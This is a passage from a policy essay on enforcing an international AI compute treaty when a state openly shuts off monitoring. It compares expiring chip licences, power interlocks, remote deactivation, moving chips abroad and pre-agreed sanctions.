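Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their treaty would leave too little warning because it lets countries keep their chips. If governments instead dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a state breaking out might need a decade or more to rebuild, and the work would be conspicuous enough to give others time to intervene. Such a treaty could still work with responses as slow as those seen in Iraq and Iran.

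Switching the chips off would delay a breakout much less than destroying them, since the host could turn them on again within hours or days. But it would make a breakout easier to recognise. If every chip at a site is supposed to be off, governments need only detect heat or heavy power use, which they can do from outside.

The MIRI researchers reply that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty should be enough to stop rogue states even if the chips remain. They believe inspectors can track chips and check how they are used, and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Letting countries keep using chips would also give them a reason to join. Because the draft treaty would gather chips into declared sites, other states would know where to find them and could disable them if necessary.

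This is a good answer to the fear of secret cheating, but if a host openly shuts off the monitors, only the part about enforcement still applies. Enforcement may be credible against a small state with one large data center. It is much less credible against the United States or China, each of which has nuclear weapons and could veto action by the treaty's council. For those two countries, the case for having fewer chips is stronger than the paper suggests.

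A similar disagreement arose over the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its main plan lets countries keep building data centers while they slow research into better algorithms. In the online discussion, one commenter preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another argued that the less computing power the world had, the better. A co-author replied that Plan S, a stricter alternative, was a serious proposal and might be better than the main plan.

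Governments could also choose a middle option and limit the number of chips. The MIRI draft would let its council cap the number of AI chips made each year, partly to keep states from stockpiling them for a breakout. Such a cap would slow the decline in warning time that Gan describes. Reducing the number of chips at a site would lengthen any given run proportionally, so a run with a tenth of the chips would take ten times as long. But if the number of operations needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, better algorithms would cancel out a tenfold cut in just over two years. A limit on chips would therefore give lasting protection only if the restrictions on research also held, and those would be harder for inspectors to check than the number of chips.

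## Can equipment be designed so that disabling it fails or costs the host?

A host can always cut a cable in its own building. But an inspector can install monitors that keep recording after the power fails, and chipmakers can build AI chips that stop working when the monitoring stops. Governments can also keep the chips in another country, or agree beforehand how they will respond to a shutdown. These measures deter an open shutdown only if they make the host lose more than it gains.

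### Outlasting the cut

The monitors in an AI data center need very little electricity compared with the chips. If each of the 500 network taps at a site with 200,000 chips drew 100 watts, together they would draw 50 kilowatts, compared with about 280 megawatts for the chips and their cooling. To run the taps for a week without mains power, the inspector would need 8.4 megawatt-hours of batteries, or about two or three of the container-sized units that power grids use. Running them for the 90 days between the IAEA's service visits would take 108 megawatt-hours of batteries, which would be hard to fit into the host's building.

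Storage is easier. If a tap produced a 32-byte hash for every megabyte passing through a busy 100-gigabit link, the hashes would take up about 35 gigabytes a day, so ninety days of them would fit on a single large drive.

Batteries make monitors take more work to disable. Someone in a switch room can turn off every monitor that runs only on mains power. If the monitors have batteries, the host has to send people to the cabinets and cables, where they must break seals while cameras are still recording. A monitor can also send a last message when the mains fail, giving the time and whether anyone had opened its cabinet, so the inspector has more information than a lost signal would provide.

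A second link mainly protects against accidents. If a cable and a satellite link each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, the inspector loses both for less than an hour a year, compared with about 88 hours with only one link. A host can still deliberately cut the cable and unplug the dish, but it can no longer blame the outage on someone accidentally digging through the cable. A second cable would help less than a satellite link, because both cables would cross the host's territory.

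All this equipment is in the host's building, and the host can eventually remove it. Recordings that stay on site may become something to bargain with, as they did in Iran. A satellite link could send them out, but it would put a rival's transmitter in a building full of trade secrets, and Cankaya's design lets data leave only by a few controlled routes. A host could also reasonably object to tonnes of lithium batteries next to its servers. Even if it accepted them, the batteries would give the inspector a longer record but would not limit what the host could do with its chips.

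### Making a deliberate shutdown plain

The inspector can also put each monitor on the same circuit as the chips it monitors. If the monitor has no battery, an ordinary power failure stops both, and the gap in the record does little harm because the chips computed nothing. If the monitor stops while its chips keep running, either it has broken down or somebody has disconnected it. Large sites have many circuits, so one fault would not stop all the monitors. A monitor with a battery could also report that the circuit had lost power.

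To use this evidence, the inspector has to know from outside whether the chips are running. Infrared satellite images might show this for a whole site. The grid operator's meter might as well, though the host can usually direct the operator. Neither is likely to show it for one row of servers, so the method works best when a host disables monitoring across a whole site.

Inspectors who live at the site could see whether someone had opened a circuit breaker, and a government would probably believe its own nationals more readily than a rival's data. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts American and Chinese inspectors on site for larger training runs and requires its technical body to pass everything it learns to both countries, unfiltered. Other governments would still have to rely on these two rivals, so adding inspectors from a few uninvolved states would help.

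Suppose the host would lose 60 from sanctions if most governments joined in, but only 10 if they disagreed about what had happened. If the chance of agreement is 50%, the host's expected loss is 35. It gained 40 from an open shutdown in the earlier example, so it would go ahead. If witnesses raised the chance of agreement to 90%, the expected loss would be 55, which is more than the host would gain.

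A host can try to split a mixed team, as Iraq did in 1997 when it barred only the Americans. An agreement could require Butler's response by treating the exclusion of one nationality as the exclusion of all. But each additional foreign inspector is another person who might steal secrets, and adding nationalities doesn't make it harder for a host to expel the whole team.

### Chips that stop when permission runs out

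Nuclear plants are fail-open, meaning they keep running when monitoring stops. AI chips could be designed to stop as well, which is called fail-closed, because designers can make a chip check for a valid digital permit before it runs.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across it. Each block controls something essential, such as addition or the routing of data. The permit, or licence, works in five steps:

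1. When the chip powers up, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the part of the chip it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licences.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
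5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the block shuts off its part of the chip.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion, so even 10,000 blocks would add only about 0.5%.

The issuer can attach conditions to its signature. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could slow down unless the inspector regularly confirms, from records of their work, that they are complying. An agreement could also make the signature conditional on the monitors working and the host admitting inspectors. The host would then have to keep the monitoring running to use its chips.

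Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-class chips with seven-day licences, and the host expels the inspectors just after a renewal. The table uses the same computing speed as before and assumes the lock holds.

| Day | What happens | Operations without a licence | Operations with a seven-day licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The issuer renews the licences, then the host expels the inspectors | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The issuer withholds further renewals | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
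| 7 | The licences run out | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵, and the chips stop |
| 21 | Monitoring had returned by about now in the quickest past cases | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 145 | Without a licence, the site completes a run the size of Grok 4's | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

In its seven days, the host could exceed the draft treaty's training limit 24 times over, or use all the chips to run models it already had. But it could complete only about 5% of a training run the size of Grok 4's. If each idle chip could earn $2 an hour, the site would also lose $4.8 million a day, which a government might easily bear. The cap on computing is therefore probably the stronger deterrent. In the earlier example, the licence would deter the host by cutting its gain from 40 to below the 35 it lost from an open shutdown.

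### How long should a licence last?

A shorter licence limits the host more tightly but leaves less time to repair a broken link. Licences for 100,000 chips would have to expire after seven hours to keep the chips below 10²⁴ operations in total. A seven-day licence would keep a site below that limit only if the site had about 4,100 chips or fewer.

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so the parties have time to switch to a satellite link or carry the data by hand if the network fails. Renewing 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would take 100 million licences, which at 64 bytes each would fit on a memory stick.

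The issuer could top up seven-day licences every day. The host would never hold more than seven days' allowance, but an honest site could keep running for almost a week if the supply of new licences were interrupted. The site would still need new licences after every power failure, because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts. At a site with 96 hardware failures a day, the issuer would have to answer requests around the clock.

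### Interlocks and off-commands

A power interlock could make existing chips shut down when monitoring stops, without any changes to the chips. The monitors would send regular heartbeat signals to a sealed switch on the chips' electricity supply. If the signals stopped for longer than an agreed time, the switch would cut the power until somebody got the monitors working again. The dead man's handle in a train cab works similarly, braking the train if the driver lets go.

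Such a switch would sometimes shut down honest sites. Suppose three monitors watch each of 500 groups of chips, and each monitor has a 2% chance of failing in a given month. If one failure were enough to cut the power, about 29 groups would lose power every month. If two of the three monitors had to fail, fewer than one group a month would. These figures assume that the monitors fail independently. A faulty software update could stop every monitor at once, and the switch would then shut down the whole data center. In a fail-open design, which leaves the power on when monitors fail, the same fault would only leave the inspector without monitoring data.

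An interlock gives less protection than a lock inside the chip, because the switch is in a building run by the host's electricians. The interlock may only force them to break into a sealed device instead of opening a breaker, though that would at least make the host's intention plain.

Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also allows remote deactivation. The technical body would report that it could no longer tell what the chips were doing, the Executive Council would decide to act, and the chips would receive a command to stop.

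However, a host that has just cut the monitoring link can probably block the shutdown command too. Petrie chose an expiring licence because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded and disconnected.

The council must also agree on the command, so the United States and China can each veto the deactivation of their own chips. The chips keep running if the members cannot agree to deactivate them, but stop if the members cannot agree to renew a licence. An agreement that included both mechanisms would have to specify which rule applied to a council member's own data centers, and neither country would find that easy to accept.

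The notes to the draft treaty mention two stronger versions. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, or they could require every new chip to have a lock that needs approval from several countries. Scher and colleagues left both out of the treaty text and kept to what they call "minimal deterrence methods".

### Would the lock hold?

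A host that has expelled the inspectors can work on the locked chips for as long as it likes, and it can practise on spare chips beforehand. Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret project by a non-state group with about $1 billion. In an open shutdown, the blocks would have to withstand a state openly trying to unlock chips in its possession, which he treats as a more ambitious test.

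Petrie's defence relies on putting thousands of blocks on each chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the adjacent circuits, then do the same on every other chip, which could make physical tampering too slow to be useful. But a flaw in the shared design, or the theft of the issuer's signing key, could unlock many chips at once, so Petrie proposes mixing several types of block on each chip and using different keys for different batches.

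Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation chips would be robust enough. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' protections, and engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip leaves the factory. The problem would be worse if the host had designed or made the chips, because it would know them better than the inspector. This could be the case in the United States or China, which both make AI chips.

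*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses an alternative that puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor is easier to protect physically than a circuit inside the chip, but it creates a single point of failure.

Even a temporary lock would be valuable if it took long enough to undo. If unlocking the chips took six months, governments would have most of that time to respond while the chips were idle. But if it took less than a week, the host could finish before its last licences ran out, and the lock would give governments no extra time.

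### Who would suffer from a mistake?

By the time a treaty took effect, hospitals, banks and power companies might depend on models running on the locked chips. A lost key or a dispute over renewals could stop those services even if the host had done nothing wrong. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

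Slowing the chips would be less drastic than shutting them down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance (2026)* argues that a complete shutdown goes too far because it also interrupts harmless work on the same system. The paper proposes throttling to contain a dangerous AI model, but a treaty could use the same method. The chips would have to slow down a great deal, because at 10% of normal speed, 100,000 of them would still pass 10²⁴ operations in about three days. At 1% they would need 29 days, but would then be of very little use to a hospital.

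*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)* suggests that chips without a valid licence could still perform a basic set of safe actions. For example, an agreement might let them run a few approved models. This would keep essential services going, but the host could also use the models for its own purposes, so the agreement would have to exclude any model that could help build a more capable successor.

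### Who holds the switch?

Whoever issues licences could use them to demand something unrelated to AI, such as a trade concession. A major power may find this risk the hardest to accept, because it would be giving a rival control over part of its economy. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

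An agreement could do this by having several licence issuers and requiring signatures from some of them. If it needs *k* signatures from *n* issuers, any *k* of them can keep the chips running, and

*n* − *k* + 1

can stop them by refusing. With five issuers and three signatures needed, no single rival could stop the chips, and the host could not keep them running without two other issuers even if it was an issuer itself. If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop the chips. At the other extreme, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions that a licence from any one of a set of governments could be sufficient. This protects the host best against blackmail, but one loyal ally could keep its chips running after a shutdown.

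An agreement between only the United States and China can require either one country's signature or both to license chips. Requiring one lets each country license its own chips, while requiring both lets each country stop the other's. Sharing the decision more widely requires other governments that both countries trust, and these may be hard to find.

Baker and colleagues also describe a version that gives the inspector no veto. A few of the host's own chips, known to the inspector, would approve the licences, and the inspector would watch all communication with them. That could reveal hidden data centers, because their chips would need licences too. But if the host openly shut down the monitoring, it would still be able to approve its own licences.

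### Where chip locks stand in 2026

The tools in use can track chips but not lock them. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 to let customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and it now covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that non-US cloud companies that rent out its chips would have to use the tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). The US Commerce Department uses the tool's records in its audits.

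Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from booting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. In November 2026 he was planning another bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The American semiconductor industry's trade association had called even compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the tracking rules, says prototypes of location checks already work on H100 chips.

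A chip lock controlled by the American government would work for export controls but not for a treaty with China, which would want a say in the licences. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)*, manufacturers would probably not build licensing into new chips unless a law or treaty required it.

The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs and the data it exchanges, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that engineers could adapt them to enforce a maximum set by a licence. Scher and Thiergart think licences may be possible on current chips through an update to their firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. The chips would not need an internet connection, because someone could deliver each renewal on a drive.

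Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible within months. The estimate assumes that states would face serious consequences if caught tampering, and it does not cover a host that has already expelled the inspectors.

Old chips are a further problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* notes that chips without such features will stay in service for a long time, although their share of the total will fall as new ones replace them. If the total number doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, only an eighth would be unlocked after three years. But a falling share is a poor measure of the danger, because one country could still have 100,000 unlocked chips.

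### Moving the chips to another country

A host cannot use chips in another country if that country cuts off its access. The notes to the draft by Scher and colleagues suggest moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The draft itself relies on a departing state to give up its chips. Moving them abroad while the state still wanted to be a member would avoid relying on its cooperation after it decided to leave.

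Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and keeps 40,000 of them abroad. If it shut out the inspectors at home, it would have only 60,000 left, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 242 days instead of 145. Keeping all the chips abroad would leave it with none, but few governments would agree to that.

Two rivals could instead place chips on each other's territory. If the United States and China each had 100,000 chips and swapped 40,000, each would still have 100,000 within its borders. A country that broke the agreement would lose its chips abroad but could seize the same number at home. The swap would limit that country only if the chips it seized had locks and their owner controlled the licences. Each country would also be running its models in a building controlled by the rival most likely to steal them.

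The debate over American-owned data centers in the Gulf is about chips housed in a third country. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, with American companies operating data centers there. Supporters argued that American operators would keep the chips under American control. Critics worried about chips reaching China and about depending on a foreign government for important infrastructure.

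Both sides are partly right, because they describe different kinds of control. An American company can own the chips, hold the passwords and choose the customers, but the Emirati state would still control the land, electricity, network connections and visas. If an AI agreement covered the campus, the Emirates would be the host and could do there what Iran did at Natanz.

The United States could respond, for example by withholding new chips, and a tracking tool might show that chips had moved. But the United States could not get them back without Emirati help. The Gulf is also within range of Iranian missiles, so the chips might be exposed to an Iranian attack even if the Emirati government left them alone.

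Moving chips abroad is therefore most useful when the new host has little to gain from using them itself and would lose a lot by taking sides. A small country with few AI engineers might qualify, but the United States or China could put heavy pressure on it. Spreading the chips among several countries would reduce what any one of them could seize or withhold. It would also require inspectors to get visas from more governments.

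### Raising the price of a shutdown

With reciprocal inspection, a host that expels inspectors can expect its own inspectors to be expelled in return. The Soviet Union faced this risk during the dispute at Votkinsk, and the United States and China would each want to keep watching the other's data centers.

The threat is weaker against a country that has decided to break out, since it no longer needs to know whether its rival is complying. Carrying out the threat would also leave both countries unmonitored. Reciprocity would do little to restrain smaller hosts with no inspectors abroad, because they would have no access to lose.

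Benefits that stop when monitoring stops can influence more countries. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members may keep using AI chips as long as inspectors can supervise the chips. Chip sales between members normally get approval, but sales to outsiders normally do not. Scher and colleagues add that members could stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

These benefits would end at different speeds. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, which would hurt a country that relied on foreign computing. A country with its own chips would feel the loss of new supplies only gradually, as its equipment aged. It might finish a forbidden training run within weeks but not run short of replacements for years. The countries with the most chips, which would be the most dangerous if they broke out, are therefore the hardest to influence by withdrawing these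 benefits.

Governments can make the penalty for disabling equipment harsher and faster by agreeing on it beforehand. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal did this through a mechanism known as snapback. If a party complained that Iran was not complying, suspended United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

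Snapback works like an expiring licence, because the penalty takes effect unless there is agreement to prevent it. But it did not persuade Iran to reopen the bombed sites, and its 30-day period would be too slow for AI, where a host could exceed a training limit within hours.

An AI agreement could set a faster timetable. It might give the host 24 hours to readmit inspectors after a site stopped transmitting data, then suspend its chip purchases and cloud access, and impose sanctions after a week. If sanctions failed and a state attacked a data center, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require the attacker to announce publicly what would make it stop. The other parties would promise not to retaliate if the attack was measured.

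An automatic penalty could also punish a host that had done nothing wrong. A storm that cut both links for two days might trigger sanctions, and a mistaken military response would be far worse. The early steps should therefore be easy to reverse, and the host should be able to pause the countdown to the next step by letting inspectors in. A guilty host could also gain a day or two this way, but only by opening the building to inspectors.

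Governments might also hesitate to impose a promised penalty on the United States or China. The chip licence has an advantage in those cases, because the chips would stop working without anyone having to make a difficult decision at the time.

| Remedy | Effect on detection | Effect on the host's gain | Effect on the host's cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries and local storage | Longer record, clearer cause | None | Slightly more work | The host can keep the recordings |
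| Second link | Fewer innocent gaps | None | Little | The host may fear leaks |
| Monitors on the chips' own circuits | Easier to tell a fault from intent | None | Higher if more governments agree on the cause | Needs outside evidence that the chips are running |
| Witnesses from several states | More credible account of the cause | None | Higher if more governments agree on the cause | The host can expel them |
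| Expiring chip licence | Little | Capped while the lock holds | Idle chips | The host has time to work on the hardware |
| Power interlock | Makes tampering plain | Lower until the host gets around it | Idle chips until then | The switch is in the host's building |
| Remote deactivation | None | Lower if the command arrives | Idle chips | A cut link or a veto can block it |
| Chips in a third country | Depends on the new host | Lower by the share kept abroad | Possible loss of those chips | The new host gains the leverage |
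| Reciprocal inspection | Worse for both sides if carried out | None | Loss of inspections abroad | Weak against a host that is breaking out |
| Benefits tied to monitoring | None | Slightly lower over time | Higher, but often slowly | Weakest against countries with many chips |
| Responses agreed beforehand | None | Lower if they stop the host early | Higher and sooner | Governments may not carry them out |
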